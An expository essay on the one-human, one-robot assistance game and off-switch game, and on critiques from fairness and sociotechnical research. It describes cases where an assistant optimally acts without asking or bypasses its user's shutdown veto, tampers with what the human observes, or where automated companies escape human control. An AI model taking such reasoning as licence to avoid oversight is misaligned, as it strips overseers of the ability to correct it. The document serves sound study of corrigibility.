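# Abstraction traps in framing AI alignment as a two-agent problem

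## What the one-human, one-robot models assume and prove

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to do what people want when nobody can write down everything they want. One influential theory, which took its present form at the University of California, Berkeley, in the mid-2010s, treats the problem as a two-player game between a human who knows what she wants and a robot that has to find out. "Robot" here means any AI system, including a chatbot. Researchers have proved appealing results in these two-agent models. The best known is that a robot unsure of the human's wishes will let her switch it off.

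Anyone who has to approve a real system needs to know whether a guarantee for one human and one robot still holds for a product that one company builds, another installs, thousands of people use and others merely live with. The answer depends on what the model contains and which of its parts the proof depends on. Critics from science and technology studies have named two mistakes that are relevant here. The framing trap is failing to model the whole system over which a criterion such as safety should hold. The portability trap is assuming that a solution for one social setting will work in another. It is hard to judge whether either criticism applies to a given result without the definitions and the arithmetic. Both are short, and the central theorem takes a few lines.

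### The assistance game

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the standard definition of the one-human, one-robot model. Inverse reinforcement learning, the older technique in the title, means watching someone act and working out which reward function (a numerical scoring of outcomes) would make those actions the best available. It has two faults as an alignment method. A robot that watches a person fetch coffee every morning and adopts the reward it infers will try to get coffee for itself. The technique also assumes that the person acts as though nobody were watching, so it doesn't allow for her teaching the robot by explaining a step or showing it where the coffee is kept.

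Hadfield-Menell and colleagues replaced it with a game in which both players collect the human's reward and only the human knows, at the start, what that reward is. They called the game cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or CIRL. Most later work says "assistance game", and some authors keep CIRL for the simplest kind. In symbols the game is a tuple,

$$M = \langle S, \{A^H, A^R\}, T, \{\Theta, R\}, P_0, \gamma \rangle,$$

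and the paper's own toy example gives every symbol something to refer to. A person needs office supplies. She can make two items by hand, after which a far more productive robot makes a large batch, and only she knows how she weighs paperclips against staples.

| Symbol | What it is | In the office-supplies game |
|---|---|---|
| $S$ | the possible states of the world | paperclips in stock, staples in stock, round number |
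| $A^H$ | the human's possible actions | make two staples, one of each, or two paperclips |
| $A^R$ | the robot's possible actions | make 90 staples, 50 of each, or 90 paperclips |
| $T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)$ | the transition function: how likely each next state is, given the present state and both actions | new items go into stock |
| $\Theta$ | the possible reward parameters θ; only the human sees the true one | a number from 0 to 1, the weight she puts on a paperclip |
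| $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$ | the reward, identical for both players | θ for each paperclip, 1 − θ for each staple |
| $P_0(s, \theta)$ | the prior: how likely each starting state and each θ is, which both players know | every θ equally likely |
| $\gamma$ | the discount factor, from 0 to 1: how much later rewards count | 1, so both rounds count in full |

A random draw from $P_0$ sets the starting state and θ. Only the human sees θ. At each time step, both players see the current state, choose an action, receive the same reward, and see each other's action. The transition function then produces the next state. In the office-supplies version, the players take turns, so the human's action counts only in the first round and the robot's only in the second.

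θ stays fixed throughout, and the definition puts no limit on what it may stand for. In a podcast interview with Filan (2021), Dylan Hadfield-Menell, the first author, allowed that θ could represent something like a welfare function in the moral philosopher's sense. He added that it might then no longer be reasonable to suppose that the human observes it at the start. If θ is closer to how someone feels from day to day, she may well know it, but it will not stay put. The assumption that θ is both known and constant is easiest to defend for a small, settled preference, and the paperclips are one.

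In this literature, "optimal" also describes a pair of policies, one for each player, where a policy is a rule for choosing what to do next based on what the player has seen. The optimal pair has the highest expected total reward, as if the human and robot had agreed on their strategies before she learned θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a planner can find this pair by solving a POMDP (a planning problem with hidden information and a single decision-maker), and that the robot needs to keep track of only the current state and its belief about θ. The calculation assumes that the human's policy could be programmed into her, which they call "clearly infeasible in reality". So even within the two-agent frame, a theorem about optimal pairs is about a human who follows her policy in the pair.

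The definition has barely changed in ten years. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) uses almost the same tuple, with one human user, one robot and a prior known to both. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) lets θ change from round to round and studies how the two players could learn to cooperate over many rounds, but still has one informed human, one assistant and one common reward. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help a person build houses in Minecraft. Earlier experiments had fewer than twenty possible goals, while this one has more than $10^{400}$, along with far more possible states and actions. A simulated builder working alone placed or broke about 200 blocks and completed 71% of the house. With the assistant, it placed or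 broke about 158 and completed 80%. Real participants also needed fewer actions with the assistant than alone. The game still has only one human and one assistant, and its reward counts correctly placed blocks.

### Why the human teaches and the robot learns

Suppose θ is 0.49, so the human values a paperclip at 0.49 and a staple at 0.51. If she considered only her own turn, she would make two staples, worth 1.02 to her, rather than one of each, worth 1.00.

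A robot that assumes she acts as if alone sees her two staples and concludes that θ is below one half. Its average guess is 0.25, which makes 90 staples look by far the best choice. It makes them, and they are worth 90 × 0.51 = 45.9 to her. If she had made one of each, the same robot would have inferred that she was indifferent and made 50 of each, which would be worth 50 to her. She would have given up 0.02 on her own turn and gained 4.1 on the robot's.

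The same calculation works for every θ. If the human makes two staples and the robot then makes 90, she gets a total of 92 × (1 − θ). If she makes one of each and the robot makes 50 of each, she gets 51. The even split is therefore better for her once θ exceeds 41/92, and by symmetry it stays better until θ reaches 51/92, a range of roughly 0.446 to 0.554. A human who ignored the robot would choose the even split only when θ is exactly 0.5. Averaged over all values of θ, the improvement is small, about 0.27 on a total of 69, because it arises only where she is nearly indifferent and a wrong inference is easy to make.

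The human in this example teaches without being told to, because the robot's output counts toward her own payoff. The robot has a reason to learn because its payoff depends on a number it cannot see. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the example to prove that in some assistance games the human does better by departing from the expert demonstration that the robot expects. They then ran a simulation in which a robot watched a demonstration on a grid map before acting alone. Over 500 random draws of the reward parameters, demonstrations designed to inform the robot did better on every measure they used than demonstrations that collected the most reward. The demonstrator was an algorithm, so the result is evidence about the incentive to teach but doesn't show whether people respond to it.

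A robot can be hard to correct if it doesn't allow for the user trying to teach it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac consider a block-building task with two possible target shapes, in which the robot interprets each of the user's moves as if she were building alone. If it starts out more than two-thirds confident in the wrong shape, then once the structure reaches a certain half-built stage, none of her available moves will stop the robot from finishing that shape. A robot that expects her to choose moves to show which shape she wants identifies the right one after a single move.

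All of this depends on modeling the human as someone who makes her own decisions. An earlier model of assistance, by Alan Fern and colleagues in 2014, treated the person as part of the environment, one more process for the assistant to predict. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this the key difference from their own model, because a person modeled as part of the environment has no incentive to teach.

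The shared reward also removes the conflict of interest in what economists call the principal–agent problem, where an employer (the principal) tries to get an employee (the agent) to serve the employer's interests, but the employee has desires of his own. The robot in an assistance game has no such desires. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write that misalignment in AI "arises entirely from the information asymmetry" between the two sides, since anyone who knew the correct reward function could program it in. Later claims depend heavily on this strong premise. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that assistance games remove the incentive to deceive that comes with training on human approval, because the assistant's score depends on the user's true reward and not on her opinion of its work. This is right as a contrast between two training targets, but a common payoff does not always lead to honest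 behavior. According to *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), Scott Emmons and colleagues found that an assistant in such a game can still have reason to tamper with what the human observes when neither player sees the whole state.

### The off-switch game

The result that people most often want to carry into practice concerns shutdown. A machine with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, because, in Stuart Russell's phrase, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, cut the assistance game down to a single decision to see when that reason disappears. (The paper came out in the 2017 proceedings of the IJCAI conference, and later authors often cite it under that year.)

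The robot has one action in mind, $a$, which is worth $U_a$ to the human. She knows $U_a$. The robot has only a belief about it, a probability for each possible value. It moves first and can do one of three things:

- act at once, which bypasses the human (disabling the switch would be one way);
- wait, written $w(a)$: announce the action and let her either allow it or press the switch;
- switch itself off, written $s$, which counts as zero.

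It may seem odd to let the robot decide whether the human gets a say. Hadfield-Menell explained to Filan that the aim was to measure the incentive for oversight, and for that the model needs an option without any. The payoffs, the same for both players, are these:

| The robot's choice | Human presses the switch | Human lets it proceed |
|---|---|---|
| Wait, $w(a)$ | 0 | $U_a$ |
| Act at once, $a$ | $U_a$ | $U_a$ |
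| Switch itself off, $s$ | 0 | 0 |

The human's choice makes a difference only in the top row. Write $\pi^H(U_a)$ for the probability that she lets the action proceed when it is worth $U_a$ to her. The robot's incentive to defer, Δ, is then the expected value of waiting minus the value of the better alternative:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\pi^H(U_a)\,U_a] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U_a],\, 0\}.$$

The averages are over the robot's belief. The robot waits when Δ is positive, but when Δ is negative it does better to act at once or switch itself off, whichever it expects to be worth more.

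In an example with invented numbers, the robot's action is worth +10 to the user with probability 0.6 and −8 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 8 = 2.8, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits, a rational user who knows the true value allows the good action and blocks the bad one, so waiting has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The incentive to defer is therefore Δ = 6 − 2.8 = 3.2, which equals the expected harm that the user's veto prevents, 0.4 × 8.

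Theorem 1 of the off-switch paper generalizes the sum. If the human is rational, meaning she allows the action when it is good for her and stops it when it is bad, then Δ is never negative, whatever the robot believes. If the robot also gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad, Δ is positive and waiting is the only optimal choice.

The proof is short. With a rational human, waiting pays the larger of $U_a$ and 0 in every case, so its expected value is $\mathbb{E}[\max(U_a, 0)]$. Without her, the robot must commit to one option for all cases and gets $\max(\mathbb{E}[U_a], 0)$. Choosing the better option case by case can never average out worse than choosing one option for every case. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues liken this to a standard result of decision theory, that free information has non-negative expected value for a decision-maker who can use it. They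 also put Δ in a form that is easier to compute:

$$\Delta = \min\{\Pr(U_a>0)\,\mathbb{E}[U_a \mid U_a>0],\;\; \Pr(U_a<0)\,\mathbb{E}[-U_a \mid U_a<0]\}.$$

The left-hand term is what the robot gains by waiting rather than switching off, and the right-hand term is what it gains by waiting rather than acting at once. In the constructed example they are 6 and 3.2, and Δ is the smaller one. The example loses no generality by using two outcomes instead of a full distribution. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) models Nature as first drawing the utility and showing it only to the human, and derives the value of each robot action for any belief the robot has about that utility. If the human is rational, these values depend only on the probability that the action is good, its average utility if good, and its average utility if bad. Any belief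 for which these are 0.6, +10 and −8 gives the same Δ of 3.2.

The theorem determines the sign of Δ but not its size. If the payoffs stay the same and the probability of the good outcome rises to 0.99, acting at once is worth 9.82 and waiting is worth 9.9. The robot still waits, but gains only 0.08 by doing so. If the good outcome is certain, Δ is zero and the robot has no reason to prefer waiting to acting.

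### What the proof leans on

For the robot to have a reason to defer, the user's decision has to carry information about what the action is worth to her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show this by replacing her with a chance event. Suppose that in the constructed example a weighted coin comes up "proceed" 60% of the time, so the overall rate of approval is the same as before. The coin approves good and bad actions at the same rate, so waiting is worth only 0.6 × 2.8 = 1.68, less than the 2.8 from acting at once, and the robot bypasses the switch. Its incentive to defer came entirely from the link between the user's choice and $U_a$.

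She must also know enough. In the original game the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows and more. Garber and colleagues dropped that assumption, kept the human perfectly rational, and found that optimal play can involve avoiding her veto. In their example a user wants some files deleted. She alone knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant alone knows whether the code it has obtained suits the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely:

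| | Old-style code | New-style code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the user can base her decision only on her own version. She refuses on 1.0, where the average payoff is negative, and agrees on 2.0, for an expected payoff of 1. The best policy is for the assistant to run old-style code without asking and wait only when it has new-style code, which raises the expected payoff to 1.75. The assistant then acts without asking in half of all cases. In half of those, a quarter of the total, the user would have refused, even though the two share the same payoff and neither makes a mistake. Obvious repairs can also backfire. Garber and colleagues construct cases in which giving the human more information, or the assistant less, makes the assistant defer less often. People worry about shutdown mainly for systems that know more than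 their users, so this finding limits the theorem's practical reach.

The result also requires that both players have exactly the same payoff, that asking the human does not reduce it, that there is only one round, and that the robot learns about the objective only from whether the human presses the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that with another source of information, the robot might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide. Later papers have relaxed several of the conditions one at a time, but nearly all of them still model one human and one robot. Some drop the assumption that the user is rational, since users may in practice be hurried or confused.

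The first papers claimed fairly little about how far their results extend. "The Off-Switch Game" presents its game as an abstraction, like the Prisoner's Dilemma, that stands in for situations with many humans and many machines. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say they believe its core insight generalizes, but they offer no proof and list "adding a second human" among the questions for future work. They also remark that H and R could represent, at the extreme, the whole human race and all AI systems, which assumes that the human race has one utility function. Hadfield-Menell was plainer about these limits with Filan, calling CIRL the "simplest base case" and describing assistance games as primarily an analytical tool. He said that merely designing a current system as the solution to an assistance game would not meaningfully reduce existential risk. He also said that the game people are really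 playing with AI involves several people and changing rewards.

Summaries of this work tend to be looser than the theorems, which concern one person's θ. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, in a single line on earlier work, credit the two founding papers with showing that an optimal assistant would avoid "misalignment to human values". The philosopher David Thorstad uses the same work in an argument about real catastrophes. His *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) examines the claim that dangerous AI systems would be hard to shut down, and adds to an existing formal model a stage at which a human may ask the machine to stop. He argues that such a request is credible evidence that carrying on could be disastrous, so a machine that cares about the outcome will often prefer to comply. He calls this the lesson of "one standard solution to the shutdown problem", namely CIRL. The argument follows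 the reasoning of Theorem 1 and, like the theorem, requires the person who asks to know something the machine does not. Thorstad doesn't claim a guarantee, but uses the argument to shift the burden of proof onto those who predict resistance. Still, his model also has only one human, and in a real emergency an operator could easily say stop while a customer says carry on.

### What the models contain and what they leave out

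The assistance game and the off-switch game contain:

- one human, who has a single reward function, knows it, and (in Theorem 1) acts on it without error;
- one robot, which has no interests of its own and collects the human's reward;
- a prior over what the human might want, known to both players;
- a world state, and a transition function that says how the two players' actions change it;
- in the off-switch game, one proposed action, a switch that works unless the robot bypasses it, and a payoff of zero for "off".

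They do not contain:

- **A second person with interests.** Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a robot that serves a group of people with competing objectives as an interesting extension and do not pursue it.
- **An employer or a vendor.** A designer does appear late in the off-switch paper, where she sets the robot's uncertainty using market research on its future customers. She has no payoff. Nothing in the model lets her gain from a robot that serves the customer badly.
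- **Law.** No action is forbidden. If something illegal is worth +10 to the user, it enters the calculation as +10, unless her own reward function already counts the illegality against it or the modeler has struck the action from the robot's list.
- **Everyone else.** Other people are part of the transition function, along with the weather. Their reactions can change the next state of the world, but what they gain or lose enters the score only as far as the human's reward function happens to count it. They have no switch to press. If they object, the robot has a reason to wait only when the objection tells it something about what the user wants.

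## The abstraction critique and whether it applies to alignment

Computer scientists routinely leave out details, a practice they call abstraction. Students learn early to treat a program as a box with inputs and outputs, and to ignore both what happens inside it and where the inputs come from. The best-known argument that this habit goes wrong when applied to social goals comes from fair machine learning, a neighboring field that tries to build predictive systems that do not discriminate. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), writing as members of that field, called most of its individual papers excellent on their own terms but objected to the method those papers share.

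"Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems" mainly argues that fairness is a property of institutions such as courts and employers, not of the software they use. Software is only one component of a court, so a proof that the software is fair applies the word "fair" to the wrong object. The right object is what science and technology studies calls a "sociotechnical system", in which people, organizations and machines together produce the result.

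### A fairness guarantee and a judge

Selbst and colleagues illustrate this with the pretrial risk score, which estimates how likely an arrested person is to miss a court date if released. A vendor might offer a guarantee of this kind: use these cut-offs between low, medium and high risk, and your treatment of racial groups will differ by no more than some stated percentage. But the score detains nobody. A judge reads it as a recommendation and then decides, and judges follow such recommendations inconsistently. (Selbst and colleagues cite other people's research for this and collected no court data of their own.)

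An example with invented numbers shows how the guarantee can fail even when the software stays the same. Without the tool, a judge would detain 30% of defendants from group A and 50% of those from group B. The tool recommends detaining 30% of each group. If she always follows it, the 20-point gap disappears and the guarantee holds. If she follows it in a random half of her cases and uses her own judgment in the rest, she detains 30% of group A and 40% of group B. The tool has halved the gap, but its guarantee is false. If she instead rejects two in seven of its recommendations to release group B defendants and follows all the others, she detains 50% of group B, and the gap is again 20 points.

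This is the framing trap. The vendor's model leaves out the judge, who is part of the system that is supposed to be fair. Selbst and colleagues describe three frames of increasing width. The algorithmic frame contains only the relation between a model's inputs and outputs, and fairness can't be defined within it. In the data frame, researchers can also question the inputs and outputs themselves, for example by asking which groups the training data describe. Most work on fair machine learning uses this frame. A guarantee about who goes to jail requires the sociotechnical frame, which includes a model of what the judge does.

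The portability trap is trusting a solution outside the setting it was built for. Programmers fall into it easily because they value reusable code, and machine learning makes reuse easy by sorting problems by the type of task. Predicting who will reoffend, who will default on a loan and who will make a bad employee are all "classification", so one algorithm seems to fit all three. Avoiding one of the two traps can make it harder to avoid the other. A designer who avoids the first by modeling the judges of one county has built something that may not suit the next county, even though both use it for bail.

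Of the other three traps, the formalism trap is failing to account for the full meaning of concepts such as fairness, which depend on procedure and context, are open to dispute, and cannot be settled by mathematics alone. The ripple effect trap is failing to see how a new technology changes the behavior and values of the social system it enters. The solutionism trap is failing to recognize that the best solution may not involve technology.

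Selbst and colleagues take their remedies for the first two traps from science and technology studies. The sociologist John Law used the phrase "heterogeneous engineering" for designing with both people and machines in mind. A mobile phone, for instance, can make calls only if there are also chargers, network companies, regulators and technical standards. For the risk score, this means including judges, their incentives and their institutions in the model, though no one can engineer the judges' decisions.

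The remedy for the portability trap comes from the anthropologist Madeleine Akrich, who studied light bulbs and generators that French engineers had designed for a development project. The equipment failed in West Africa. The engineers had assumed different electrical standards and had not considered how villagers might share a generator or how anyone would meter and pay for the power. Akrich called such built-in expectations about use a "script". A script works only where the arrangements it relies on exist, so Selbst and colleagues want designers to write down the intended uses and limits of their code. They overreach when they say that moving to a new context will always disrupt the outcome, since a few failures cannot establish that. The more useful lesson is to find out which local arrangements a design depends on.

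### From fairness to AI safety

*AI Development for the Public Interest* (Andrus, Dean and colleagues, 2021) extended the critique to AI safety. Its practical concern is how to train graduate students, and it compares three research fields by the danger each addresses: extinction in AI safety, inequity in fair machine learning, and accidents in the study of robots and vehicles that work around people. It treats all three as attempts to avoid the framing trap. Classical AI took a machine's objective as given and studied how well the machine pursued it. AI safety researchers ask whether people intended that objective, which brings a person into the model. The paper cites the assistance game as an example.

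They grant, then, that the field widened the frame, but they complain that it stopped too soon. In their account, AI safety researchers consider society mainly when humanity's survival is at stake. The formal work starts from objectives and perfectly rational agents, an approach borrowed from mechanism design, the branch of economics that designs rules for self-interested participants. When researchers do consider ripple effects, they add them to the model as further features. For example, they might include how self-driving cars affect traffic and road design without asking whether self-driving cars should become the main way to travel.

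The abstraction critique is weak evidence against any particular alignment result. Andrus and colleagues take their example of an overly narrow frame from fair machine learning, where researchers have treated loan decisions like pretrial detention. They don't show a deployment in which a theorem about assistance games fails. Their best point is a brief remark that some AI safety formalisms, including the assistance game, can serve both as mechanism design and as a kind of interface between a user and a robot. One human may be enough to model an interface, but rules for how a society should control its machines have to deal with people who want different things. An argument that moves from the interface to those rules therefore changes frames without proving that its conclusions still hold.

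### Is alignment a property of one system?

The critique works for fairness because fairness is a property of institutions, so it carries over to alignment only if alignment is too. There is an established case that safety is such a property. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) draws on the engineer Nancy Leveson and a field with decades of experience of accidents in automated systems. On this view, safety is an emergent property that arises from how the technical, social and institutional parts work together, so no design choice about the model alone can secure it.

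However, alignment and safety are different properties. An assistant that helps its user commit fraud is aligned with her but unsafe for others, and a misaligned system may be harmless because it is too weak. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026), a position paper from November, insists on this distinction even though it argues against most hopes for alignment. If every bad outcome counts as evidence of misalignment, the word just means failure in general. Großmann compares alignment to negligence law, which judges an act by what people could have known beforehand. Alignment likewise needs a target, set in advance, that behavior either matches or doesn't.

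On that narrow reading, "does what its user wants" is a real property of a system in relation to a person. Whether the Minecraft assistant of Laidlaw and colleagues places the blocks its partner wants does not depend on courts or employers. A two-agent model can include everything this criterion covers, and one that does avoids the framing trap. "Is good for the people it affects" is a different criterion, and no model with one human can include it unless that human's reward function already gives due weight to everyone else's interests.

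Much confusion comes from using the word "alignment" for different problems. Grietzer (2024), writing for the AI Objectives Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI and institutions, lists six problems that people call "the alignment problem". They include making AI systems good at solving problems as specified and making sure that these systems lead to desirable long-term outcomes for society. Grietzer argues that a "Berkeley Model" of alignment, which took shape around UC Berkeley's research group in the late 2010s, reduced all six to teaching an AI agent a human utility function, on the assumption that success at this would be effectively enough for a good future. Grietzer acknowledges that technical researchers have since moved away from these assumptions, but argues that they are still common in discussions of strategy.

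Two complications remain even for the narrow property. First, it is unclear what counts as the system. Grietzer points out that a chatbot's effects come from a combination of the underlying language model, its later training, the instructions and plug-ins around it, the interface, and its users' habits. Someone who tests only the language model has already left the other parts out of the system. Second, the system may change the target. People who use an assistant every day may come to want different things, and the assistant then scores well against preferences it helped create. Großmann calls this "performative target shift". The standard assistance game rules it out because the reward parameter θ stays fixed.

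The formalism trap has a counterpart in alignment. In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) argues that assuming the human has a utility function, as assistance games do, is an unstated ethical position. A utility function puts every outcome on one scale. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin held that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure, so some conflicts between them have no correct weighting for a robot to discover. Spizzirri concludes from Berlin's view that the assumption is false, which is too strong because philosophers still dispute that view. The objection is also weaker for smaller tasks. Spizzirri accepts that a fixed specification is often adequate for a bounded tool that people monitor from outside, and Berlin's view has little bearing on a choice between paperclips and staples. The objection matters much more if θ has to represent everything a person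 cares about.

### Simple on purpose

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues knew they were simplifying when they compared the off-switch game to the Prisoner's Dilemma and left the case of a second human for later work. Economists learn a good deal from the Prisoner's Dilemma without assuming that real economies contain only two people. A small model can isolate a mechanism, in this case the link between a machine's uncertainty and its willingness to accept correction.

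Selbst and colleagues could accept most of this. They concede that modeling the entire network of people and things around a tool would lose the benefits of abstraction, and they recommend drawing the boundary around at least one technical element and one social one, as the off-switch game does. The game also models how the person responds to the machine's recommendation (the term $\pi^H$ in the formula for the incentive to defer), which the risk score leaves out.

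The defense covers using a model to explain something, but not using it to certify a product. In an example from the off-switch paper, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and remark that it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. In their model, a robot facing a very unreliable human may do better to act without asking. Most parents would think to give the switch to someone else, perhaps themselves or a remote operator. That is the best alternative, but it requires a second human, which the two-agent model leaves out. The advice to defer less is therefore correct for the model but possibly bad for the car.

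### What formal models are good for

A broader defense of formal work came from the same research community. In *Roles for Computing in Social Change*, Abebe, Barocas and colleagues (2019) reject the idea that technology can solve injustice by itself, but name four roles that computing research can still play. It can diagnose a problem by measuring it, and it can formalize, which forces people to state exactly what they are trying to achieve. It can also rebut claims about what technology will do, and act as a synecdoche, a part that stands for the whole, when a story about an algorithm draws attention to an older problem such as poverty.

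Their example of formalizing concerns subsidies for households at risk of a financial shock. A policymaker could reasonably aim to minimize the expected number of households that fall into hardship, or to minimize the risk to the household that is worst off. In some cases the two aims rank the households in exactly opposite orders, and a policymaker who has only said "help those at risk" has not yet chosen between them. An assistance game can also make such choices explicit. Its users must first write down who H is and what θ may include, and a vendor, a customer and a regulator can then argue about those definitions.

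Abebe and colleagues offer a theorem about risk scores as an example of a rebuttal. If two groups differ in how often the predicted behavior occurs, any well-calibrated score must wrongly label people "high-risk" or "low-risk" at different rates in the two groups, and no improvement to the algorithm can change this. Negative results like this are less vulnerable to the abstraction critique than guarantees are, because the two-agent setting is a special case in which nobody else's interests are at stake. A counterexample in that setting, such as the file-deletion game in which Garber and colleagues' assistant avoids its user's veto, refutes any general claim that covers the special case, while a guarantee proved there has not yet been shown to hold more widely.

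Each role has its own hazard, and the hazard of a diagnostic is that people turn it into a target. American regulators treat it as a warning sign of discrimination if one group's selection rate for a job falls below four-fifths of another's. Some employers now enforce that ratio while neglecting other kinds of discrimination. AI developers could likewise target a score for how readily a system accepts shutdown and neglect other safety problems.

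### Putting the ripple effects into the mathematics

Machine learning researchers have formally modeled some of the feedback between a technology and society, although critics sometimes imply that formal models cannot represent it. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies predictions that change the outcomes they predict. For example, a bank that judges an applicant risky charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

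Ordinary machine learning assumes that the data come from one fixed distribution. Perdomo and colleagues replace it with a map. Write $w$ for the settings of the predictive model and $\mathcal{D}(w)$ for the distribution of people and outcomes that results when the bank acts on that model. The quantity to minimize is the performative risk, the average error on the population that the model itself brings about:

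$$PR(w) = \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(w)}\, \ell(Z; w),$$

where $Z$ is a person's features and outcome and $\ell$ is the penalty for a wrong prediction. In practice a bank retrains. It fits a model, deploys it, collects new data and fits again. A model is "performatively stable" if this procedure returns the same model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges quickly to a stable model if the penalty is smooth and strongly convex (shaped like a bowl) and if a small change to the model causes a small enough change in the population. If any one of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle.

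Their toy example, with numbers added, also shows what the wider frame still omits. Applicants are either risky ($X = +1$) or safe ($X = -1$). The model predicts a default probability of $\tfrac12 + wX$. The true probability is $\tfrac12 + 0.2X + 0.25\,wX$, where the last term is the effect of the prediction on default.

| | Setting $w$ | Predicted default, risky applicants | Actual default, risky applicants | Average squared error |
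|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank ignores its own influence | 0.20 | 70% | 75% | 0.190 |
| Bank retrains until the model is stable | 0.267 | 76.7% | 76.7% | 0.179 |
| Bank minimizes performative risk | 0.40 | 90% | 80% | 0.170 |

The stable model is perfectly calibrated, but more risky applicants default under it than under the first model. The model with the lowest error exaggerates the risk and pushes still more of them into default, because outcomes far from 50% are easier to predict. Safe applicants gain by the same amount. The mathematics now includes the ripple effect, but it measures only the bank's prediction error and leaves out the harm that default does to applicants. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) distinguishes between wanting an accurate prediction and wanting to steer the world toward some outcome, as when a doctor predicts an illness in the hope of preventing it.

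The framework also requires the map $\mathcal{D}$ to stay fixed, so that deploying the same model at two different times produces the same population. Selbst and colleagues were concerned with less predictable changes. A county might adopt a risk score to jail fewer people, then elect a new government that uses the same score to keep people in jail. The assistance game's transition function could likewise include other people's reactions, provided that those reactions follow a stable rule. Counting what those people gain or lose would require changing the reward.

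### Would aligned assistants take care of the rest?

Another reply accepts that the two-agent problem is only part of the whole but holds that it should come first, because if every person and organization had an AI system that truly served them, they could use it to work out the remaining conflicts. In *Safety isn't safety without a social model*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2024) argues that no technical field, including alignment, is so reliably helpful that its researchers can ignore how people will apply their work. Critch had already debated the question at length with Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI systems on human feedback.

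That debate began with Critch's story about a "production web", in which companies automate their management one after another. The automated companies are faster and better at making deals, so they increasingly trade with each other, and competition rewards those that produce the most. Human boards lose track of whether the companies still serve anyone. Eventually, the companies use up resources that people need and machines do not, such as farmland and drinking water. Critch argued that the danger comes from the competition and would persist if other companies replaced these.

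Christiano asked where in the story an aligned system does anything wrong. He wanted to know why each company's AI, if it really serves its shareholders, would not warn them or spend the company's wealth on keeping them alive. He thought competition alone was too weak an explanation. On his rough figures, an owner who saves 95% of income while everyone else saves 99% would still hold about half of the original share after the economy had grown ten-thousandfold, and keeping people safe and comfortable would cost far less than the difference in savings. He thought the story described ordinary misalignment. Another participant added that a handful of governments control most of the world's economic and military power, so they could agree on how to prevent a catastrophe and enforce the agreement if honest AI advisers warned them of it.

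Critch replied that alignment comes in degrees. In his version, the automated chief executive at first consults its board regularly. The board finds that the meetings slow the company down and orders the machine to go ahead without them. The machine may warn that it will track the board's wishes less closely as a result, but it obeys. Every board does the same, while wishing the others would stop. The failure lies in the bargaining between boards. Christiano answered that a system that keeps its owners content from day to day while drifting away from what they really want is a textbook case of misalignment.

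Critch and Christiano agreed on much of what would happen but disagreed about whether to call the executive aligned. The answer depends on how much work it takes the boards to check the machine in their meetings. If a small team can do it in a few days, the boards could have kept control but gave it up under pressure, as Critch thought. If it takes about as much work as training the system, the technical problem was never solved, and Christiano's description fits better.

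They also disagreed about where an additional researcher would do the most good. Critch expected companies to pay for one-to-one alignment out of self-interest, so he favored work on bargaining and shared governance. Christiano thought that customers would be satisfied with systems that merely looked good on every available test, and that commercial pressure would therefore not be enough to make systems safe. At the time, Critch's personal estimate, made without a model, was a 10% or higher chance this century of extinction caused by cultures racing each other to give up control, and about a 3% chance of a takeover by a single system.

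"Alignment first" has another difficulty, which arises before alignment is finished. In the talk *Sociotechnical AI safety*, David Krueger describes a "ditch of danger". Nobody wants to deploy a badly aligned system, because it isn't useful. As alignment improves, the system becomes valuable well before it becomes trustworthy, and developers are then strongly tempted to deploy it. The developer collects the profit, while everyone bears the risk of catastrophe. This is an externality, which a model containing only the robot and the human it serves leaves out.

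### Whether aligned parts make an aligned whole

Großmann disputes a basic premise of the sequencing argument by claiming that alignment does not compose. If a company needs a separate proof that a group of aligned systems is aligned, the guarantee for each system did not carry over to the group. The same problem recurs when the group interacts with customers, institutions and rival groups. The paper's title is broader than its argument. Großmann accepts that narrow, well-specified objectives are achievable under restricted conditions, and denies only that anyone can guarantee alignment across open-ended use or that such a guarantee would make society safe.

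Großmann's paper collects several experiments on groups of agents. Shen and colleagues compared single AI agents with organizations of agents, all built from models trained to follow the written principles of Anthropic's Claude. The organizations met business goals more effectively but did worse on ethics. De Marzo and colleagues called an agent aligned if it followed its own default opinion, and found that pressure to conform can drive a whole population to the opposite opinion. Bajaj and colleagues found that changing only the order in which agents interact can substantially change their collective decision. Großmann concedes that this evidence is weak, because the studies define alignment in different ways and none establishes that the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with. Christiano's objection to the production web therefore applies to these studies as well.

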